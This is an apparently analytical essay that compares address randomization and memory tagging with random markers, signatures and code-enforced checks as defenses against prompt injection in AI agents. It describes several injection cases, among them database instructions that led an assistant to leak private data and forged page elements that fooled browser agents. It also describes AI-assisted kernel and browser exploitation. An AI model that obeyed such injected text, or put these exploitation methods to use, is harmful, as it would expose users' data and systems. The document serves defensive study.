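These cases and the earlier attacks suggest six conditions for ASLR to work well.

| Condition | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| The address has many random bits | Shacham and colleagues searched 16 bits in 216 seconds on average |
| Nothing useful stays at a fixed address | On Windows 7 and Ubuntu, attackers could reuse code from main programs that did not move |
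| Data memory is not executable | Browser exploits filled memory with copies of the attacker's code, so a rough guess was enough |
| A wrong guess causes a crash | Attackers could scan the memory of browsers that tolerated faults |
| The layout changes after a crash | Blind ROP could find an eight-byte value in at most 2,048 guesses because forked workers shared a layout |
| The attacker can't read an address and use it before it changes | Snow and colleagues defeated even fine-grained randomization with a script that read memory repeatedly |

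The number of random bits can differ between memory regions in one system. Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues (2014) report that standard 64-bit Linux kernels gave libraries 28 bits but the heap only 13. An attacker who needed only a heap address therefore had to guess among 8,192 possibilities.

How much a crash slows an attacker depends on how the program restarts. Okhravi and colleagues note that 16 bits of entropy can be guessed in minutes on a web server that restarts automatically, while much less entropy may be enough if someone has to restart the program by hand. If an administrator restarted it ten times a day, with a new random layout each time, guessing 16 bits would take 18 years on average.

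### Browser pages and local accounts

ASLR protects much less when the attacker can already run code on the machine, as a script on a web page does. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found ways to read and write memory in several browsers and combined them into exploits. In a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, it produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. The test did not include Firefox's sandbox, which confines a compromised page, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a computer.

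An attacker with an ordinary account on a machine is in a similar position when attacking its kernel, because they can make unlimited system calls while looking for a bug that reveals an address. ASLR then mainly forces them to find one more bug, since they need one to read memory and another to write to it. Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen working exploits for the Linux kernel this way, each from two to four bugs. It also found a place where the kernel gives an address to ordinary programs by design, which defeats the randomization without any memory error.

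Separate random offsets gave little extra protection once the attacker could read memory freely. In one exploit, the model had located the kernel's code but also needed the address of data that Linux places at a separate random offset. It found that address by following pointers stored elsewhere in the kernel. The exploit, which used bugs that developers had already patched, took less than a day and cost less than $2,000.

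An attacker who uses the agent and reads its replies is more like the browser script, while an outsider who plants a single comment is more like the remote attacker.

### Doubts about moving targets in general

ASLR is one of the few widely used moving-target defenses, which keep changing some property of a system so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. In *On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (2014), Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues recall that supporters had proposed such defenses as a "game-changing approach". Okhravi and colleagues had found more than 120 papers about them in an earlier survey. But almost nobody had tested or used most of these techniques outside research, and few studies had evaluated how well they worked in practice. Okhravi and colleagues also warn that entropy alone is a narrow and often misleading measure.

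They doubt that some of the techniques provide enough protection to justify their drawbacks. Changing a server's network address makes it harder for customers to find, and doesn't protect a victim whose own computer connects to a malicious site. Instruction-set randomization, the technique that Sovarel and colleagues attacked, slows a program down considerably without special hardware. Some versions also used such weak encryption that an attacker who could read one known instruction could recover the key. Non-executable memory, a fixed rule that processors support directly, already blocks injected code, so it provides much of the same protection as the random key with less overhead.

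Changing the target can even help the attacker. Okhravi and colleagues discuss systems that move an application among different platforms, such as operating systems. Suppose there are three platforms and the attacker has an independent 20% chance of finding a working exploit for each. If the attacker has to control all three, the chance of success falls from 20% to $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$. If a brief success on any one of them is enough, it rises to $1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%$. Lucas and colleagues' image defenses had a similar problem, because each new random draw gave a persistent attacker another chance.

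Okhravi and colleagues conclude that an effective defense has to be comprehensive (covering everything the attacker could use), timely (changing after a leak but before the attack) and unpredictable. At the time, they knew of no form of address randomization that could withstand an attacker able to read any part of memory. Bigelow and Hobson, two of those colleagues, published TASR the following year.

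### Memory tagging and the four-bit secret

Memory tagging uses a much smaller secret than ASLR. *TikTag* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes Arm's version, the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), which reached Google's Pixel 8 phone in October 2023. MTE gives every 16 bytes of memory a four-bit tag and stores the same tag in unused bits of the pointer to that memory. On each access, the processor compares the two tags and raises a fault if they differ. This usually catches an overflow, or the use of memory already released, as it happens.

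If the tags are random, a guess is right one time in 16. An exploit that needs $k$ independent guesses succeeds with probability $16^{-k}$, which is 6.3% for one guess, 0.4% for two and 0.02% for three.

Having to guess a four-bit value deters attackers mostly through the consequences of a wrong guess. It is almost no obstacle when a server restarts at once, because 16 attempts take about a tenth of a second at the speed of the attack on Apache. On a phone, however, 15 of every 16 guesses would crash an app and could leave a record. A crash can warn the victim and help the manufacturer find the bug, so someone who has paid millions of dollars for an exploit may not accept those odds.

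MTE's protection also depends on the processor stopping the program as soon as a mismatch occurs. To save time, MTE can instead report the mismatch later, which gives the attacker a short time to act.

### Testing a guess without a crash

Kim and colleagues found a way to avoid the crash. Processors save time by predicting which instructions come next, running them early and discarding the results if the prediction was wrong. A tag mismatch in this discarded work does not raise a fault. But on the Pixel 8, the mismatch affected which data ended up in the processor's cache, and an attacker could detect this by timing a later memory access, so they could try all 16 tags without being noticed. The method found the right tag more than 95% of the time, in less than four seconds, and Kim and colleagues used it to get around MTE in Chrome and the Linux kernel.

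Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, had earlier searched for this kind of leak without finding one. Skilled testers can evidently miss a leak that others find later, which is a reason to plan for a prompt marker leaking even if no test has made it leak.

Arm acknowledged the problem in December 2023. Android's security team called it a hardware flaw in the Pixel 8 and decided to address it in Android's own MTE defense. Chrome's team chose not to fix it because the sandbox around Chrome's JavaScript engine isn't meant to keep tags secret. Chrome's MTE defense was also off by default at the time.

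The attacker must control what the processor predicts and be able to measure time, which normally requires already running code on the device. Memory tags are therefore most exposed in the same situations as random addresses.

### Apple's protection for the tags

Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) with the iPhone 17 in 2025. It combines a revised form of MTE with software that sorts objects in memory by type, and it always stops a program at the faulty access. Apple includes it in devices with A19, M5 or later processors.

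Apple had dealt with a similar leak before. An earlier defense attached secret signatures to pointers, and the timing of early, discarded checks could reveal which signatures were valid. For MIE, Apple addressed three ways in which tags might leak:

- Its engineers designed the processor so that tag values don't affect work done on a prediction.
- The system frequently gives its random number generator a new starting value, so that attackers can't predict the next tags.
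- A further measure limits what an attacker can read through Spectre variant 1, an older leak of the same kind. By Apple's estimate, an attacker would typically need at least 25 suitable pieces of code to make an exploit work more than 95% of the time.

Some of MIE's protection doesn't depend on keeping tags secret. The system gives neighboring objects different tags, so an overflow from one object into the next causes a mismatch even if the attacker knows both tags.

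Apple's attack team tested Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) from 2020 to 2025. It tried to adapt known spyware attacks to MIE, then examined newer bugs that seemed most likely to get past it. The team couldn't make any of the old attacks work, even when it substituted new bugs. This is a stronger test than replaying old exploits unchanged, though Apple was judging its own defense. Apple acknowledges that an overflow within a single object can still escape detection, but says such bugs are extremely rare.

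### Attacks on Memory Integrity Enforcement

In May 2026 the security company Calif reported the first public exploit of this kind against the macOS kernel on a computer with MIE. The exploit started from an ordinary local account and used two bugs to gain full control by changing only data. A researcher found the bugs on April 25, and the team had a working exploit by May 1. Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and develop the exploit.

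Calif's *iPhone* (2026) followed in October with videos of attacks on iPhones through Signal and iMessage. MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* reports that a PDF could deliver the attack, which combined several flaws in iOS 27.0.1 and remained in place after a restart. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that the attack bypassed MIE and that Apple responded with an update.

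On November 3 Calif demonstrated another attack, on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, Apple's setting for people at high risk. Rechsteiner reports in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (2026) that the attack arrived as a PDF over AirDrop and survived a later update to iOS 27.2.

The iPhone attacks came from outside the device, where a secret tag should be hardest to learn. They show that MIE can fail there too, but not that its tags leaked. Calif withheld the technical details when it showed the attacks, and the bugs may have avoided the tag check altogether. A video also doesn't show how often an attack works. An exploit that had to guess one tag would need about 16 attempts on average to record one success, but would crash most of the phones it was used on.

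### When AI does the exploit work

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defenses that add friction from those that impose hard barriers. Friction makes an exploit tedious to write, and a model that runs many times in parallel can get through tedious steps quickly. They expect defenses that rely on friction to weaken considerably, but say that kernel ASLR and non-executable memory will remain important as hard barriers.

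Their own results suggest that kernel ASLR is a hard barrier only in some situations. Suppose an attacker has a bug that would be enough to take over a system without ASLR, and let $r$ be the probability that they also find a usable leak. If the address has too many random bits to guess, ASLR blocks a share of attacks equal to

$$1 - r$$

For remote attacks on the Linux kernel, $r$ may still be low, since Mythos Preview exploited none of the remote bugs it found. It is evidently much higher for local attacks.

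A more capable AI is no better than a person at guessing a properly random 28-bit value, but it can find more leaks and more ways to attack without knowing the address. If that raised $r$ from 5% to 50%, the share of attacks that ASLR blocks would fall from 95% to 50%, even though the entropy had not changed. Much the same is true of an unguessable marker in a prompt.

AI also reduces the value of delaying an attack to gain time for a patch. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory bugs in the Linux kernel. The model picked out 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for them succeeded. Skilled researchers used to need days or weeks to turn one published fix into an exploit. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise companies to install security updates faster.

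Commentators disagree about how much of this is new. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) says the size of the advance is unclear because the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. If those models are nearly as capable, restricting access to the strongest ones protects less. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a UK government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, down from every eight.

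Calif's experience suggests that a new barrier can still hinder an AI system working alone. Mythos Preview found the two macOS bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, but getting past MIE took human expertise. That was in spring 2026, and tests of any defense against AI-assisted attackers should be repeated as the models improve.

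## Where random markers are worth using in an agent

ASLR protects best when the address has many random bits, a wrong guess crashes the program, and the attacker can't read memory. A developer can come close to those conditions in an agent by using random values that program code checks. If only the model interprets a marker, the developer can still make the marker hard to guess, but text with a wrong marker, or none, reaches the model anyway.

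### Identifiers that code looks up

The clearest deployed example of random markers is ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. According to Choi and colleagues, Atlas gives page elements identifiers with eight random characters. If these are hexadecimal digits, as in the published example, there are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. A fake button in a product review failed against Atlas but worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, which all number their elements in order. This account comes from the researchers who attacked Atlas, not from OpenAI, and it gives little evidence of how Atlas handles injections that don't forge anything.

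A wrong identifier fails much like a wrong memory address, because code looks it up and the model's judgment doesn't affect the result. The code can also log each failed lookup, which makes failures visible to the developer, as the PaX developers wanted crashes to do. Models may sometimes miscopy an identifier, so one failed lookup is weak evidence of an attack, but several on one page are worth investigating.

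The same design works for other things an agent chooses among, such as emails, files or bank transactions. Choi and colleagues warn that on a cloud storage service, a forged file identifier could make an agent act on one of the user's sensitive files. To prevent this, a tool can issue a random identifier for each file, and the code can accept only those the tool has just issued. The code should then look up the file's owner or the email's sender itself, rather than rely on what the model copied from the text. These checks don't stop an injection from leading the agent to choose a genuine file for a bad reason.

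### What Microsoft and Supabase say about their own defenses

Microsoft's Spotlighting can put delimiters around outside text, put marks between its words, or convert it to an encoding such as base64, which represents data with 64 ordinary characters. Microsoft calls all three probabilistic and prefers deterministic defenses where they exist, because those give "hard guarantees".

In its product announcement, Microsoft says Spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks on GPT models from over 50% to below 2%. The figures come from the 2024 study by Hines and colleagues, who used ready-made attacks. When Shi and colleagues adapted attacks to a similar defense on Gemini, 65% to 82% of them succeeded.

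The version in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, uses base64 and is off by default, according to Microsoft's documentation. Base64 is a public standard, so an attacker has no secret to guess, and any protection comes from the unusual appearance of the outside text. The encoding turns every three bytes into four characters, so a document grows by a third. Microsoft warns that this uses more tokens and can push large documents past the input limit. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding to users unprompted.

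Supabase, a database company, has a server that connects AI assistants to a database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside services. In 2025 a team at General Analysis showed that instructions stored in a database could lead a developer's assistant to copy private data to a place where the attacker could read it. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes how the company had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and had checked that even weaker models resisted its test attacks. It says such guardrails "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", and Supabase's documentation page *Model context protocol (MCP)* calls the wrapping "not foolproof". A random boundary around the results can stop an attacker from forging the end of the results, but the model may still fail to follow the warning.

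Supabase also offers limits that don't depend on the model. In read-only mode, the server runs queries as a database user that can't change anything. Another setting confines the assistant to one project. Supabase recommends both by default. But an assistant in read-only mode can still reveal data, so Supabase advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data. Microsoft similarly advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

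### Signed parts of a prompt

*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) uses digital signatures where other designs use a random marker. The application wraps each part of the prompt in a tag that gives its type, source and trust rating. It computes a hash of the content and these labels, and signs the hash with a private key. Before the prompt goes to the model, a separate program called a gateway recomputes each hash and checks the signatures. If any check fails, the gateway rejects the whole prompt.

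A leaked signature is much less useful to an attacker than a leaked nonce, because it is valid only for the exact content and labels it covers. An attacker can attach a leaked nonce to any text while the nonce remains current. Signing helps most when parts of a prompt pass through several services, because the last service can check that nothing changed on the way. An application that assembles its own prompt gains less from signing, because it already knows which parts it wrote.

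Peh tested one forged tag, which the gateway rejected. The main experiment used 300 attacks that didn't forge any tags. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated restaurant reviews, half of which contained an injected order to output a particular score. Of the 300 attacks, 260 succeeded without the defense and none succeeded with it.

None of those 300 attacks contained anything the signatures could detect, so the signatures can't explain the improvement. Only the protected prompts included an instruction never to obey untrusted text, so the same tags and instruction might have worked just as well without signatures. Nobody adapted the attacks to the instruction either, so the zero is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against a determined attacker.

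Even with perfect signatures, the model has to follow the trust rating. It can't verify a signature, and the gateway may remove the signatures before the model sees the prompt, leaving only a plain label such as "untrusted". The gateway also recognizes only exact tags, whereas Choi and colleagues found that models accept delimiters with the wrong characters, so an imitation tag that the gateway passes as ordinary text might still mislead the model. Peh acknowledges that current models may obey untrusted text and says that consistent protection will require training models to follow the tags.

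Rejecting the whole prompt also means that anyone who can post a review containing a fake tag can stop the agent from processing that page. Escaping the tag characters in outside text would avoid this and requires no secret.

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the code check to the model's answer. For each query, the application generates five tags with a keyed hash. The model responds to every instruction it finds, including injected ones, but must put its answer to the user inside one tag and any other answers inside another. Ordinary code then passes on only the text in the user's tag.

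An attacker doesn't need to know the tags if the injection gets the model to put a wrong answer inside the correct tag. Known-answer detection failed in the same way, because the model supplied the secret for the attacker. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this kind of attack on the tags, with an attacker who knew everything about the method except the current tags. It never succeeded on GPT-3.5, but on Llama 3 8B it succeeded in 26% to 34% of cases, depending on the injected task.

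The random tags seem to help somewhat. When Wang, Wu and colleagues removed them, the adaptive attack on GPT-3.5 succeeded 6% to 18% of the time. When they kept the tags but removed the policy for sorting answers, the attack succeeded 34% to 56% of the time, so the policy mattered more. Removing the tags also changed the form of the prompt, so their benefit may not come only from secrecy.

The method also made ordinary answers worse. A judging model's average rating fell from 8.31 to 6.73 out of 10 on Llama and from 7.94 to 6.91 on GPT-3.5. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle the format better.

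### Rules enforced outside the model

CaMeL and Progent are designed to limit what the agent can do if an injection fools the model. In CaMeL, one model plans the task from trusted input, and a second model with no tools reads the outside text. Program code labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks these labels before every tool call. An injection can make the second model return a wrong value, but it can't add a step to the plan.

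Narisetty and colleagues report that, in the original CaMeL paper, the CaMeL agent solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. The CaMeL agent used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as the undefended one.

Progent can work with an existing agent. A language model writes the rules, and Progent's code checks each tool call against them. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments. The table gives averages over three runs.

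| Measure | No defense | Progent, ready-made attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded in banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded in Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded in office software | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

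Attacks on the office tasks failed even against the undefended agent, so those tasks lower every average without testing the defense. Without them, the three attack success rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%. The adaptive attack tried to persuade the rule-writing model to permit the harmful call. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the drop from 4.2% to 2.6% may reflect a weak attack. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle.

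Neither Progent nor CaMeL has faced adaptive tests comparable to those Nasr and colleagues ran on 12 other defenses. Progent's developers tried adaptive attacks on its rule-writing model and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues added one hand-written attack template. They consider the main open threats to Progent to be attacks that use only permitted actions and attacks optimized with access to the model's internals. Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL against an attacker with limited feedback.

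Choi and colleagues compared both systems with a nonce on field names, using the same GPT-5.2 agent and the same 108 attacks with planted data.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Nonce on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

The nonce did almost as well as Progent and is much simpler to add. Their results differ by only seven attacks, which could be chance. CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as before. In CaMeL's normal mode, 23.1% of attacks succeeded because the software lost some of the labels that record where values came from. Choi and colleagues reported this as a programming error, so even a deterministic check can fail if its code or rules are wrong.

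Even when the code is correct, checks on actions leave several gaps, which Narisetty and colleagues describe:

- They don't stop an injection whose only result is text, such as a misleading summary. CaMeL's designers explicitly leave such harms out.
- Information can leak indirectly. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks, one of which used an error that the attacker triggered.
- Labels can be wrong from the start, for example if a user pastes in an attacker's text and the system treats it as the user's own.
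- Some tasks require outside text to determine the action, such as adding a meeting from an email to a calendar. The system then has to ask the user, who may get tired of checking and approve everything.

Wang, Li and colleagues found similar tradeoffs when they tested eight defenses on tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads. No defense combined trustworthy behavior, useful results and speed. Defenses that restrict the agent's actions often cost up to three times as much as the undefended agent or refused too early to be useful on complex tasks.

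### What markers cost

A marker needs some structure to attach to. Choi and colleagues note that their nonce works for named fields and element identifiers but not for Markdown and other loosely structured text. The coding agents they attacked sometimes read GitHub comments as plain text, where only bold type and line breaks separate one comment from the next, so there is no field name to protect. If the developer can get the same comments as JSON, a nonce becomes possible.

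Defenses can also make a model leave out text that the user needs. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests can't detect this. Suppose a user asks for a translation of several product reviews, and one review contains an instruction. A model that translates the instruction and a model that silently skips it both get a perfect security score, but only the first has translated everything the user asked for.

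Hermon and colleagues built 1,168 cases in which the two behaviors produce different outputs. Without an added defense, Llama 3.3 70B resisted 47.8% of the injections and kept the relevant text in 96.5% of cases. A version trained with the SecAlign defense resisted 99.3% but kept the text in only 71.0% of cases. Defensive Tokens, another trained defense, resisted 97% to 98% on two smaller models but kept the text less than half the time. In 252 further scenarios with agents, resistance ranged from 94% to 100%, but the text was kept in only 32% to 73% of cases.

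These defenses rely on training, so the figures don't measure any loss from random markers. But developers usually pair a marker with an instruction to ignore commands in outside text, which could lead to similar omissions. That would matter a great deal in email, where many legitimate messages consist of requests. Training can reduce such omissions. When Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model to prefer keeping suspicious text as data, it kept the text in 83.2% of cases on an editing task, up from 46.5%, and still resisted over 99% of injections.

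A marker may do the most damage if the developer gives the agent more authority because of a good test result. Peh's comparison of defenses lists a "prevention rate" of 100% for Prompt Fencing and 77% for CaMeL. The 77% is the share of user tasks that CaMeL completed, not the share of attacks it stopped. A developer who relied on that comparison could choose a defense that depends on the model's compliance over one that restricts what the agent can do.

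### An email agent with a new nonce for each request

Suppose an agent summarizes a user's inbox and can send replies, and anyone can send the user an email. The application adds a suffix of six random characters to the field names of every email. It chooses a new suffix for each call to the model and tells the model to trust only fields with the current one.

An attacker might write an email whose body imitates a second email from the user's manager. An attacker who guesses the wrong suffix loses almost nothing and can try again tomorrow. The application could search incoming mail for imitations of its field names and log them, but it shouldn't shut down when it finds one.

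The suffix has about 2.2 billion possible values (31 bits). One email can contain several guesses, and each guess gets another chance whenever the agent rereads the email with a new suffix. Suppose the attacker sends 1,000 emails with ten guesses each, and the agent reads every email ten times. That makes 100,000 guesses, and the chance that at least one is right is about one in 22,000. Spam filters and limits on how much mail the agent reads from strangers would lower that chance further.

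The agent writes emails, so it could also reveal the suffix in a reply. The application will have chosen a new suffix by the time the attacker answers, and it should also put the new suffix on older emails still in the prompt. An output filter can block replies that contain the current suffix.

Most of the remaining risk comes from emails that don't imitate a field at all. Assume for illustration that 0.5% of them succeed, and that an attack with the right suffix always works. The chance that one email with one guess succeeds is then

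$$P = 0.005 + \frac{1 - 0.005}{2.2 \times 10^9}$$

The second term is less than one in a billion, so a longer suffix would make no noticeable difference. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 emails would be $1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$. The real chance is probably lower, because some agents resist every version of an attack.

The developer can do more about the damage. The checks in the next table don't depend on whether the model notices an injection.

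| What the agent may do | What could go wrong | A check outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the inbox | The summary misleads the user | Code links each item to the original email, though the user has to read it |
| Reply to an email | The reply goes to the wrong person or contains private data | Code looks up the sender by a random email identifier, and the user approves replies to strangers |
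| Forward an email | A stranger receives private data | Code allows only addresses that the user has already approved |
| Pay an invoice | The money goes to the attacker | Code compares the account number with a saved one, and the user confirms any change |

The random identifier for replies works like those in Atlas. A fake email inside another email has no valid identifier, so the agent can't reply to it. This is a better use of randomness than the suffix, because code enforces it. But the attacker's real email does have a valid identifier, so the agent still needs a rule about what it may tell strangers.

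Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook drafts emails, but the user approves and sends them. Such approval helps only if the user can see what is about to happen. Choi and colleagues found that Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without naming the element, and that coding agents justified harmful commands by citing the forged comment. For the email agent, ordinary code should therefore display the actual recipient and the full message, without the model's explanation for sending it.

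If users caught nine out of ten harmful messages this way, the risk of an attacker's email leading to one would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%. The suffix is still worth adding because it takes little effort and stops some forged fields, but it doesn't justify letting the agent send mail without approval.
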